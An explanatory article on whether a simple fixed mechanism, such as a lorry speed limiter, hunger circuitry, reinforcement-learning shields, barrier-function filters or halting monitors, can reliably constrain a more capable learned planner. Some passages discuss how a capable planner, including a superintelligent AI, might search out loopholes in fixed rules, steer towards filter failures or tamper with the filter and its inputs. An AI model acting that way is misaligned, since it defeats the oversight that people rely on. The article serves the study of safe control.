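# Can a simple fixed substrate reliably constrain a more capable learned planner?

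## What does it mean for a simple fixed part to constrain a smarter learned one?

Many control systems, engineered and biological, combine a small fixed part with a larger part that learns. The fixed part, here called the *substrate*, is meant to constrain the learned part. It may be an electronic limit, a reflex or a rule in a program, and experience does not change it. The learned part, the *planner*, models its surroundings and chooses actions. Control engineers, neuroscientists and AI safety researchers have all asked how far the substrate can govern the planner. The question becomes hard when the planner is much better than the substrate at predicting and planning.

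### Two everyday cases

A heavy lorry needs a powerful engine to climb hills, but on a level road the same engine can drive it faster than its brakes and tyres can handle. The European Communities' *Council Directive 92/6/EEC* (1992) therefore required lorries above 12 tonnes to carry a device that keeps them from exceeding 90 km/h. Under UNECE rules, these speed limiters work by controlling the fuel feed or the engine management. The driver, who is the planner in this example, reads traffic and weather, remembers the route and arranges the day around deliveries, while the limiter only compares the lorry's speed with one number.

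Hunger is a biological case. In the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, sits a group of cells named AgRP neurons, and Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, describe them as the cause of hunger. Switching these cells on makes well-fed mice eat voraciously, according to the evidence gathered in *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*. Destroying them in adult mice reduces feeding in some experiments, occasionally to the point where the animal stops eating, though not in all. A person's knowledge of shops, recipes and tomorrow's dinner is learned, and it depends on other parts of the brain. (The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whose theory Asterisk magazine has presented, divides the whole brain along roughly this line.)

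### States, rewards and policies

Much of the work on learned planners uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its standard model, the *Markov decision process*, consists of a set of states (where the lorry is, how fast it is going), a set of actions (accelerate, brake), the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the description of the state must contain everything relevant.

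A *policy* is a rule, usually learned, that maps each situation to an action. A *reward function* is the fixed rule that scores what happened and so trains the planner. A *value function* is the planner's learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will bring. For a state *s* it is commonly written

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards still to come, E takes their average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

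Stuart Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* uses backgammon to show how much simpler reward can be than value. The reward is zero for every position until the game ends, and then a number between −192 and +192. The value of a mid-game position is a very complex function, because it averages over all the remaining dice rolls. So the fixed rule fits in one line, and the planner has to learn nearly everything needed to play well.

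### Scoring, gating and taking over

One way to attach a substrate to a planner is *scoring*, in which the substrate rates outcomes and the planner learns from the ratings. Hunger works at least partly like this. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that mice overate a particular food after a single trial in which researchers stimulated their AgRP neurons and then offered that food. The stimulation had changed what the mice later preferred rather than forcing them to chew. The cells also carry the unpleasant side of hunger, and *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* suggests that this could serve as a teaching signal.

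In *gating*, the planner proposes an action and the substrate lets it through, changes it or blocks it. The lorry's limiter is a gate because the driver presses the pedal but the limiter controls how much fuel the engine gets. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based systems that act in the physical world, describes the same arrangement, in which a learned policy proposes actions and an independent mechanism authorises them. Engineers call such a gate a *safety filter*. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) designed one that changes the proposed command as little as possible, and they point out that it could filter a student driver's commands just as well as a learning algorithm's. Shields and barrier functions are more mathematical ways to build a gate.

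In *taking over*, the substrate usually does not intervene. A *runtime monitor* watches the system and hands control to a fallback when a rule is about to be broken. The fallback can be crude, such as slamming on the brakes, because it only has to be safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats gating and taking over as variants of one architecture, and the boundary between them is blurry. A gate modifies a single command and leaves the planner in charge of the next one, whereas a takeover suspends the planner until the danger has passed.

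### Influence and constraint

Scoring influences a planner, while gating and taking over constrain it. For example, suppose a reward function subtracts 1 point for each minute on the road and 1,000 points for a crash. Driving within the speed limit takes 60 minutes with almost no risk of a crash, so its value is −60. Speeding takes 55 minutes. If the driver estimates a 1 percent chance of crashing, speeding is worth −55 − 10 = −65, and the driver keeps to the limit. If the estimate is 0.4 percent, speeding is worth −55 − 4 = −59, and the driver speeds.

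The penalty was the same both times, but the driver's estimate of the risk changed. A scoring substrate fixes the penalty for a bad outcome, while the planner estimates how likely that outcome is and decides whether the benefit justifies the risk. A larger penalty means the driver will speed only when the estimated risk is lower, but it never rules out speeding altogether. If the penalty is large enough and every journey carries some risk, the driver will never take the lorry out of the depot.

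A speed limiter applies however much the driver would gain by going faster. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) similarly treats people's critical needs as hard constraints that must hold at all times, and puts their values into the objective that an AI system maximises. The drawback of a hard constraint is that it also applies when breaking it would do good. *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (Transport & Mobility Leuven, 2013) gives the main reported drawback of lorry limiters as limited lorries taking many kilometres to overtake one another while traffic backs up behind them.

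### What "reliably" and "more capable" could mean

In its strongest sense, "reliably" means that the rule is never broken, whatever the planner proposes. Hobbs and colleagues use this sense when they define an assured mechanism as one that keeps the system safe for all time, regardless of the controller above it. Such a guarantee is a theorem about a mathematical model of the system, and they warn that it no longer holds when the real machine differs significantly from the model.

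A weaker reading is that the constraint *rarely* fails, but the meaning of "rarely" depends on whether failures are counted per hour, per decision or per run. Commercial aviation calls an event "extremely improbable" at a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Wabersich and Zeilinger let the designer choose a minimum probability that every constraint holds at every step of a run. A filter that is right 99.9 percent of the time on each decision, with independent errors, has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand decisions without a mistake. Failure rates also usually describe faults that occur by chance. A planner that gains something when the substrate fails may steer towards the failures, and then the old rate no longer predicts how often they occur.

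The weakest reading is that the fixed part constrains the planner *only in familiar conditions*. Engineers write these conditions down as an "operational design domain", which Bajcsy and Fisac explain as the circumstances and assumptions about behaviour under which a system can be expected to operate safely. For aircraft collision avoidance, this domain includes limits on the thrust and angle of attack that each aircraft can apply. *Physical AI* similarly says that a separate enforcement mechanism can hold a general-purpose policy within a narrower, validated scope. Part of the problem is then whether the planner can take the system outside that scope.

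A planner is "more capable" than its substrate if it predicts better, plans further ahead and has a wider choice of actions. This does not require general intelligence, and a small neural network can qualify. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a learned policy keeps small drones apart when satellite positioning is degraded, resolving conflicts through manoeuvres that take several steps. A filter that looked only one step ahead kept interrupting those manoeuvres. However, the filter provided an explicit guarantee on the filtered action that did not depend on how the policy behaved, and the policy had no such guarantee. The simpler part can therefore be worse at the task and still be the part whose behaviour an engineer can certify.

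### Four questions to ask of any substrate

Whether a given substrate can hold a given planner comes down largely to four questions:

1. Does the substrate observe the facts that matter?
2. Does it control the outcome?
3. Does its rule express what was wanted?
4. Can the planner alter it?

The lorry limiter measures only the lorry's own speed, not the posted limit, the ice on the road or the queue around the bend. Using a model of speeds and crashes, Transport & Mobility Leuven estimated that limiters cut fatal lorry crashes on motorways by about 10 percent in countries where lorries may do 90 km/h. Where the posted limit is 80 km/h, the estimate was about 2 percent, because the device stops only the worst offenders. These figures rest on the model, as the accident statistics showed no effect that the researchers could attribute to limiters. The same study describes intelligent speed assistance,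 which also gets the local limit from maps or road signs. Hunger draws on more information than the limiter does, partly because it responds to the planner's predictions. Walker and colleagues found that the prospect of going without food rapidly activates AgRP neurons, just as cues that predict a meal quiet them. Learned predictions let the drive respond to more, but they also mean that the learned part can mislead it.

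A substrate can detect a danger perfectly and still be unable to do anything about it. A device that only restricts fuel cannot hold back a lorry that gravity is pulling down a steep hill. A gate also has to act while a safe action still exists. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but braking can no longer save it. Hunger makes going without food unpleasant but does not force a person to eat. The decision to look for food also depends on competing drives and learned cues, as *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* explains.

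A substrate may observe and control everything it needs to and still enforce the wrong thing. "Below 90 km/h" is a stand-in for "at a safe speed", but on a foggy night a car can obey the limit and still be going too fast. Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Advice to microwave the food in a bowl breaks no obvious rule, but following it is dangerous if the child picks a metal bowl. They note that such constraints are hard to write out exhaustively by hand. Evolved drives can have a similar problem. A drive that makes energy-dense food more appealing during shortages helps an animal survive, but *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* raises the possibility that the same mechanism now contributes to overeating where such food is everywhere.

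The Council of the European Communities addressed the fourth question in its directive, which says that limiters serve no purpose unless they are good enough to rule out fraud. Sources disagree on how common fraud became. Transport & Mobility Leuven cites a Canadian government review of experience abroad that reported a high incidence of tampering, but the people whom the Leuven researchers surveyed did not consider it a major problem. People now alter hunger as well. Drugs that imitate the gut hormones GLP-1 and GIP have become mainstays of obesity treatment, and *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* reports that activating the receptors for these hormones reduces the activity of hunger cells in mice. When someone takes such a drug to lose weight, a plan made in the learned part of the brain weakens the signal from the fixed part instead of overriding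 it.

### Two opposed intuitions

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about whether a simple fixed part can constrain a smarter learned one, often because they have different intuitions about checking and searching. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on its author's disagreements with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, guesses that most of them come from Christiano's belief that verifying a solution is generally easy, which he has sometimes put as "verification is easier than generation".

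On that view, the substrate has an easier job than the planner. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, where filling in the grid takes many attempts but checking a finished one is trivial. Preparation can make checking even easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition. In control engineering, Wabersich and Zeilinger observe that finding a safety filter is in general less complex than finding the best policy, because the filter only has to keep the system safe, not make it perform well. Hobbs and colleagues add that verifying safety gets no harder as the controller above grows more complex, and that the verification doesn't need repeating when that controller changes. If they are right, the planner's capability hardly matters, since the substrate can block a dangerous step without any analysis of the plan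 behind it. Wei also lists exceptions where checking is harder than proposing, such as a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to suggest but years to test.

The opposite intuition is that a fixed rule gets weaker as the planner improves. The rule-maker must foresee every way to satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose, but the planner needs to find only one, and it can keep looking after the rule-maker has stopped. A better planner searches more widely, so it is more likely to succeed. Russell applies this argument to proposals for provably enforceable restrictions on the behaviour of superintelligent machines, and compares the task to writing tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent. He is no more hopeful about sealing such a machine behind a firewall, since no one has yet built a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans. A proof does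 not fully answer his objection, because it covers only the rule as written and the system as modelled, and can miss loopholes that depend on something left out of either.

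## How can a simple filter hold any policy inside a safe set?

Some filters provably keep a system safe whatever its planner proposes. The proofs rely on the *safe set*, the states from which some course of action avoids failure forever. If the system starts inside this set and the filter never lets it leave, it cannot fail. Most of the work is in computing the set, and the method depends on whether the system has a finite number of states, like a board game, or varies continuously, like a car.

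### A shield worked out by hand

A *shield* is a safety filter computed automatically from a formal rule and a finite model of the environment. Bloem and others proposed attaching shields to running systems in 2015, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning.

A cart on a straight track with a wall at the end is enough to show the construction. The cart's state is its distance from the wall, from 1 to 10 cells, and its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step the planner lowers the speed by one, holds it, or raises it by one, and the cart then moves at the new speed. The floor is sometimes damp, so a moving cart may slide one extra cell. The cart must never reach the wall.

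The model leaves out the cargo, the destination and everything else that doesn't affect whether the cart crashes. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that leaving these details out can make it possible to compute a shield even when the same methods could not find the best policy for the full problem.

The next step is to treat the model as a game for two players. The planner picks the speed, and an imaginary opponent then decides whether the cart slides. A real floor has no intentions, but if the cart can survive the worst possible opponent, it does not need luck. The computer now works backwards from the crash:

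1. It marks every state in which each available action lets the opponent cause a crash at once. At speed 2 and distance 2, slowing to speed 1 moves the cart one cell, or two if it slides, and two cells take it into the wall. The other actions are worse. The same reasoning marks distance 1 at speed 2, and distances 1, 2 and 3 at speed 3.
2. It marks every state in which each action lets the opponent reach a state that already has a mark. At speed 3 and distance 5, slowing to speed 2 leaves the cart three cells from the wall, or two after a slide, and speed 2 at distance 2 has a mark. Distance 4 fails in the same way.
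3. It tries again and finds nothing new. At speed 3 and distance 6, slowing to speed 2 leaves at least three cells, which is enough to slow to 1 and then stop. Further passes would change nothing, so the search ends.

The unmarked states form the safe set. For each of them, the computer lists the actions that keep the cart in the set whether or not it slides:

| Current speed | 1–2 cells from wall | 3–5 cells | 6–9 cells | 10 cells |
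|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 2 | marked | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | marked | marked | 2 | 2 or 3 |

*Permitted next speeds for the cart.*

This table is the shield, and it does no planning while the cart runs because the search has already done it. For example, the shield keeps the cart from being five cells from the wall at speed 3. In that state the cart has not broken the rule and could not crash on the next step if it slowed down, but two slides in a row would put it into the wall.

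According to Könighofer and colleagues, the search takes time proportional to the size of the game. But the game grows quickly. The cart has 40 states, and two such carts together have 1,600. Shields now exist for models with billions of states, but some real applications would need more.

Rules can also involve memory. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The state must therefore include how long ago the valve last switched, which brings the game to 602 states. From these rules, the search derives a shield that forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six.

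Alshiekh and colleagues prove that shields built this way enforce the rule and interfere as little as possible. Interference is minimal because the shield blocks an action only when the opponent could then break the rule through a sequence of moves that the model allows. In some environment consistent with everything observed so far, permitting the action would therefore create some chance of a violation that no later choice could remove. Any shield built on the same model would have to block that action too.

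### Filtering before or after the planner chooses

A shield can act before the planner chooses, by giving it the list of permitted actions to choose from. This works only with learning algorithms that accept such a list. A shield can also act after the planner chooses, letting a safe action through and replacing an unsafe one. This second version works with any planner, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

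Replacing the planner's actions complicates its learning. Suppose the planner proposes speed 3, the shield substitutes speed 2, and a reward follows. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the proposal of speed 3 or crediting it with the reward. If the proposal gets the reward, the planner has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield makes them harmless. Penalizing the proposal doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions either, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

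Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings. Two were small grid worlds, one with bombs and one with a moving opponent, where a robot had to visit coloured regions in order. Computing the shields took 2 and 0.6 seconds, respectively. Only the unshielded learners collected negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the grid with bombs, an unshielded learner that faced large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, while the shielded learner did. This directly compares a scoring substrate (the penalty) with a gate (the shield), although in a very simple world.

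The other tests used a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface, and the learner's score stayed about the same. In the tank, learners reached the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

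Könighofer and colleagues report a similar result for a simulated delivery drone sharing a grid with another drone. They computed the shield as if the other drone were trying to cause a collision. Over five training runs, the shielded learner had no collisions and settled on a good route far sooner than the unshielded one. The unshielded learner eventually earned about as much reward, but it had collisions while learning to avoid them.

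### Allowing a small risk

Planning for the worst case can rule out nearly everything. If a sensor has any chance of failing, an opponent who controls the sensor can make it fail at every step. A *probabilistic shield* replaces the opponent with probabilities and blocks an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

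risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of each, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of failure that any policy could achieve from there. The formula assumes that the planner will act as safely as possible from the next step on.

Suppose the cart slides on 10 percent of its moves. At speed 3 and five cells from the wall, it crashes only if it slides twice in a row, so the lowest achievable risk is 1 percent. At four cells the risk is 19 percent, and at three cells a crash is certain. If the cart is eight cells away at speed 2 and the planner wants speed 3, the cart will end up five cells from the wall with probability 0.9 and four cells away with probability 0.1. The risk is therefore 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 19% = 2.8 percent. A shield with a 5 percent threshold permits this move, but blocks it from seven cells, where the risk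 is 27 percent. The worst-case table requires ten cells.

The designer also chooses a *horizon*, the number of future steps over which to count the risk. Over an unlimited future, any repeated small risk becomes a near certainty, so an unlimited horizon would make the shield almost as strict as the worst-case shield. If the horizon is too short, the shield misses later crashes. For example, if it counts only crashes on the next step, speeding up from seven cells has a risk of zero.

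Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the horizon in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their simulated environments, the planner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding risky one, then follows its choice for 100 steps. The final policies had a 40.1 percent chance of an unsafe run with horizons of up to 75 steps, and a zero percent chance with a horizon of 100. In another environment, the planner collects rewards near a gravity well. Lengthening the horizon there from 6 steps to 200 cut the chance of an unsafe run from 47.1 to 1.5 percent, but also cut the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

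These shields have no memory, so they check each action against the full threshold, however much risk the planner has already taken. If the cart takes its 2.8 percent risk on each of 100 trips, it has about a 94 percent chance of crashing at least once, even though the shield approved every action.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this by adding a risk budget to the state. Each action must assign a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by probability, cannot exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its lowest achievable risk. Suppose the cart starts with 5 percent and speeds up from eight cells. The unlucky branch needs at least 19 percent, which leaves at most 3.4 percent for the lucky one. If the cart then slows down without sliding, it has at most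 2.7 percent left. If someone wheels it back for another trip in the same run, the shield will block the same sprint, because the sprint needs a budget of 2.8 percent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that chooses actions using the current state and budget keeps its total risk within the original limit, both during and after training.

The tests covered a media-streaming task, four grid worlds and a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 states. The shielded learner stayed within its safety bound throughout. It learned somewhat more slowly than an unconstrained learner, and much more slowly where the shortest route was too dangerous and it had to find a detour.

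Allowing a little risk can also make learning easier. In a second drone demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, wind had a 5 percent chance of displacing the drone at each step. They compared risk thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 percent over 20 steps. With a threshold of zero, the drone took a long detour around a building. The two looser shields let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and collected more reward than with the strictest shield or no shield.

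Pranger and Könighofer set thresholds of 1 and 0.1 percent for a robot crossing slippery tiles beside lava. The shielded learners fell into the lava only a few times during training. The unshielded learner eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In a second grid, where an adversary patrolled the route, they used a worst-case shield with a threshold of zero. The shielded robot quickly learned to reach its goal and kept clear of the adversary, while the unshielded robot never learned to avoid it.

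### Barrier functions and the braking car

A car's speed and distance vary continuously, so no table can list every state. Engineers can describe a safe set with a formula instead. A *barrier function* h assigns each state a number that is non-negative inside a safe set and negative outside it. The filter then limits how fast this number may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and can fall quickly, but at the edge h is zero and cannot fall at all, so the system cannot cross. If α(h) equals h per second, h stays at or above h(0)·e^(−t), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

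At each moment the filter looks for the command u that is closest to the planner's proposal and still meets the condition:

minimise |u − u_planner|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

If the proposed command already meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. In many machines the command affects dh/dt linearly, which makes the smallest change that meets the condition simple enough to compute many times a second.

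Consider a car driving towards a stationary obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the strongest deceleration the brakes can provide. Stopping takes v²/(2b) metres, so a natural choice is

h = d − v²/(2b)

which is the distance left over if the car brakes fully from now on. At v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), with b = 8 m/s² and d = 30 m, stopping takes 25 m and h is 5 m. If the car brakes at a m/s², then

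dh/dt = −v + v·a/b = −20 + 2.5a

With α(h) = h per second, h may fall by at most 5 metres per second. The condition −20 + 2.5a ≥ −5 gives a ≥ 6 m/s². If the planner proposes braking at 7 m/s², the filter changes nothing. If it proposes braking at 3 m/s² or accelerating, the filter brakes at 6 m/s².

Braking at 6 m/s² all the way would take about 33 m, which is too far. The filter therefore continuously recalculates the required braking, which rises to a little over 7 m/s² as h shrinks, then eases off as the car creeps towards the obstacle. α sets how early the filter steps in. At this point, the car could still coast if h were allowed to fall four times as fast, but would already have to brake at 7 m/s² if h were allowed to fall only half as fast.

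Suppose the road is wet and the brakes really provide only 5 m/s². Stopping now takes 40 m, but the obstacle is 30 m away, so the car hits it at 10 m/s even with full braking. The filter still calculates a margin of 5 m when the true margin is −10 m, so its guarantee fails although the planner has not changed. A planner that predicted the wet road could have braked earlier, and the filter would have allowed it, because the filter only sets a minimum amount of braking. But safety would then depend on the planner's skill, and the filter was supposed to remove that dependence.

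### Checking that there is a way back

For a complicated machine, engineers may not find a formula for h. A *predictive safety filter* instead tests each proposed action by simulating it for one step, followed by a simple backup controller for a fixed number of steps. If the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a region where the backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter is of this type.

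The method works because the filter approves a proposal only if it leaves the system a backup path to safety. If the next proposal fails the test, the filter can still follow the backup path from the previous test. Engineers therefore have to verify only the backup controller.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends this to systems whose dynamics are unknown in advance. The filter learns to predict the system with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error margin with each prediction. It accepts a state only if the backup could recover from it with a high enough probability. The failure probabilities allowed at each step add up to a bound for the whole run, so a limit of 1 percent over 1,000 steps means 0.001 percent per step. The theorem holds for any learned policy, but it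 assumes that the engineer already has a backup controller, a region in which that controller is safe, and known limits on outside disturbances. This is less knowledge than a complete model requires, but it must come from outside the learning process.

### Why the planner's ability drops out

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) proves a general version of these results. It starts with a Markov decision process and adds a set of failure states that the system must avoid with probability 1. The largest safe set, Ω*, contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. An action is safe if all of its possible next states lie in Ω*.

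A *perfect* filter is a function φ that takes the state s and the proposed action a and returns the action to execute. It has two properties:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action for every state s in Ω* and every proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. In this *filtered* process, the planner proposes an action a, the environment carries out φ(s, a) and the planner receives the reward for the action carried out.

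The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and does not change over time, that every run starts in Ω*, that the transition probabilities and rewards stay fixed, and that rewards are bounded, along with some technical conditions on the sets involved. Under these assumptions, the system never leaves Ω*, whatever policies the learning algorithm tries. An algorithm that converges on ordinary processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one. The best policy in the filtered process, running behind the same filter, earns as much in the long run as the best policy that never fails.

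The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts in Ω*, and whatever action the planner proposes, φ returns one whose possible outcomes all lie in Ω*. The next state is therefore in Ω*, and the same argument applies at every later step.

The proof does not depend on how the planner chose its action, so it covers a random policy, an expert one and one that is trying to crash. A planner could search a million futures for a way to drive the cart into the wall, but it would still have to choose a speed from the table, and no sequence of permitted speeds leads to the wall. The planner's ability makes no difference because it can affect the system only through its proposals, and the filter has a safe response to every proposal. This assumes that the planner cannot alter the filter or its inputs, and ensuring that is a separate problem.

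The performance result is more surprising, since people often expect a filter to hold a learner back. The best achievable value V in the filtered process satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′) ]

where r is the reward, γ discounts the future and E averages over the possible next states s′. As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones, because the filter turns every unsafe action into a safe one and leaves each safe action alone. The maximum is therefore the same as the maximum over safe actions. That is the equation for the best policy that never fails, and it has only one solution.

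The comparison is with the best policy that never fails, and a policy that accepts failures can earn more. In Brorholt and colleagues' simulation of two roads, the policies that took the risky road earned 9.57 on average, and the safe ones earned 5.12. The theorem also needs a perfect filter. A shield that never let the cart exceed speed 1 would be just as safe as the table above, but the cart would take longer to reach its destination.

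The planner should also train with the filter switched on. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a planner that did not account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the system oscillated between the planner's proposals and the filter's corrections. With the filter on during training, the planner trains on the results of these corrections and can learn to make better proposals, even without information about the filter itself.

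### Limits on average cost

Much research on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker kind of constraint. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each failure has a cost, and the planner maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total cost within a budget:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ budget

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred satisfies the constraint. The policy may even crash on every icy morning if icy mornings are rare enough. Such a limit makes sense for costs that average out, such as fuel or wear. Oh and colleagues argue that it is the wrong kind of guarantee for catastrophic failures, because it applies to the average over many runs and does not protect any particular run.

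The experiments compared the two approaches in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. A small two-wheeled car either drove to a target while avoiding four pillars and a wall, or circled as fast as it could without crossing a wall. The comparison methods included constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which learns under a set limit on violations, and a standard learner whose attempt ended after a violation. Each method had five training runs per task.

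The car's sensors produced 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second. Exact methods for computing the safe set are impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, so Oh and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the safe set and carry out an emergency manoeuvre. They then built two filters. One relied on the network's estimate of whether the car was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car nearly stopped without a violation.

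The simulation-based filter had no violations in either task. The filter that relied on the network's estimate had some, though fewer than either comparison method. CPO had the most violations in the target task and the second most in the circling task. Learners behind either filter matched or exceeded the final rewards of the other methods. In the circling task, the simulation-based filter led to the highest reward, even after CPO had trained for much longer.

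These filters are less simple than a speed limiter because they contain networks that were trained before the planner. The learned estimate alone let some failures through, and adding a simple test of whether the car could still stop eliminated those failures. The test relies on the simulation being accurate, not the network, and an accurate simulation is much easier to arrange for a simulated car than for a real one.

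### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees require a model that covers what the real system can do. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the game counts as won if the environment does something the model rules out. This convention is sensible because no shield can account for events outside its model, but it means the guarantee ends at the first such event. The wet road is one example, and the table above would fail in the same way if the cart could slide two cells instead of one.

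Part of the model can be learned. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and their method estimates the probabilities during training. A cautious shield can then block the actions that would show that it is too cautious. They therefore let the planner ignore the shield and take a random action 5 percent of the time. This improves the model but leaves some training steps unprotected.

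The filter must also observe the state correctly. In the *Seaquest* experiment, the learner received only images of the screen, while the shield received the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. A physical machine has to estimate such quantities from its sensors. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield offers no protection if a vision system misidentifies an object. When the filter observes only part of the state, one option is to permit only actions that are safe in every state the system might be in. This makes the shield more restrictive, and computing an exact one can be extremely hard or impossible.

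Finally, a safe action has to exist. Oh and colleagues prove that from any state outside Ω*, no fixed policy is certain to avoid failure. In such states, Pranger and Könighofer's shields permit only the least risky actions. For a cart moving at speed 3, four cells from the wall, the least risky action is to brake, which still ends in a crash 19 percent of the time.

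## Which rules can a simple monitor enforce, and which are beyond it?

Shields and barrier functions enforce rules of the form "never enter a failure state". Some rules that people want machines to follow do not fit this form. For example, a paid order should eventually arrive, and a clinic's booking system should not reveal who is ill. No monitor that can only observe a program and stop it can enforce either rule exactly.

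### Rules that stopping can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) worked out the limits of monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it just before a step that would break a rule. Firewalls work this way, as do the parts of an operating system that control access to files. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead.

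One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending any message after reading a file, which could keep a downloaded program from leaking the file's contents. The monitor needs only two states, however long or sophisticated the program is. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything. The first file read moves it to "file read", where it halts the program at any attempt to send a message.

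Schneider shows that a halting monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. The rule judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. If the rule forbids the beginning of a run, it also forbids every continuation. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a forbidden beginning through in the hope of a good ending.
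3. Every run that breaks the rule breaks it after a finite number of steps. Otherwise there is no moment at which the monitor should act.

Rules that meet all three are *safety properties*. "Never collide" is one, and so is "never open a file without permission".

"Eventually deliver" fails the third condition because a seller who has sent nothing ten years after being paid might still deliver tomorrow. Computer scientists use the term *liveness property* for rules like this, which require something good to happen eventually. Schneider describes a monitor that blocks every action except delivery once the seller has taken a payment. The seller can still do nothing, and the monitor cannot force a delivery.

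A deadline turns the rule into a safety property, because "deliver within 30 days" has a definite moment of violation. A halting monitor still cannot enforce it, since the 30 days run out even if the program is stopped. Schneider points out that a limit measured in program steps would be enforceable, because halting the program also halts the count. So a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties, and only those whose violations it can both detect and prevent by stopping the program.

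"Leak no information" fails the first condition. Suppose the clinic's system answers a stranger's enquiry about a patient with "no appointments available this week". This gives away the diagnosis only if the system would have answered differently had the patient been healthy. A system that leaks and one that doesn't can therefore produce identical runs, and a monitor that observes a single run cannot tell them apart. Engineers instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading a file, which prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages like a request for the time.

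Even the ban on sending depends on how well "send" is defined. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and the monitor covers only those its designer identified.

### Letting the monitor edit actions

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions of its own. Computer scientists call such monitors *edit automata*.

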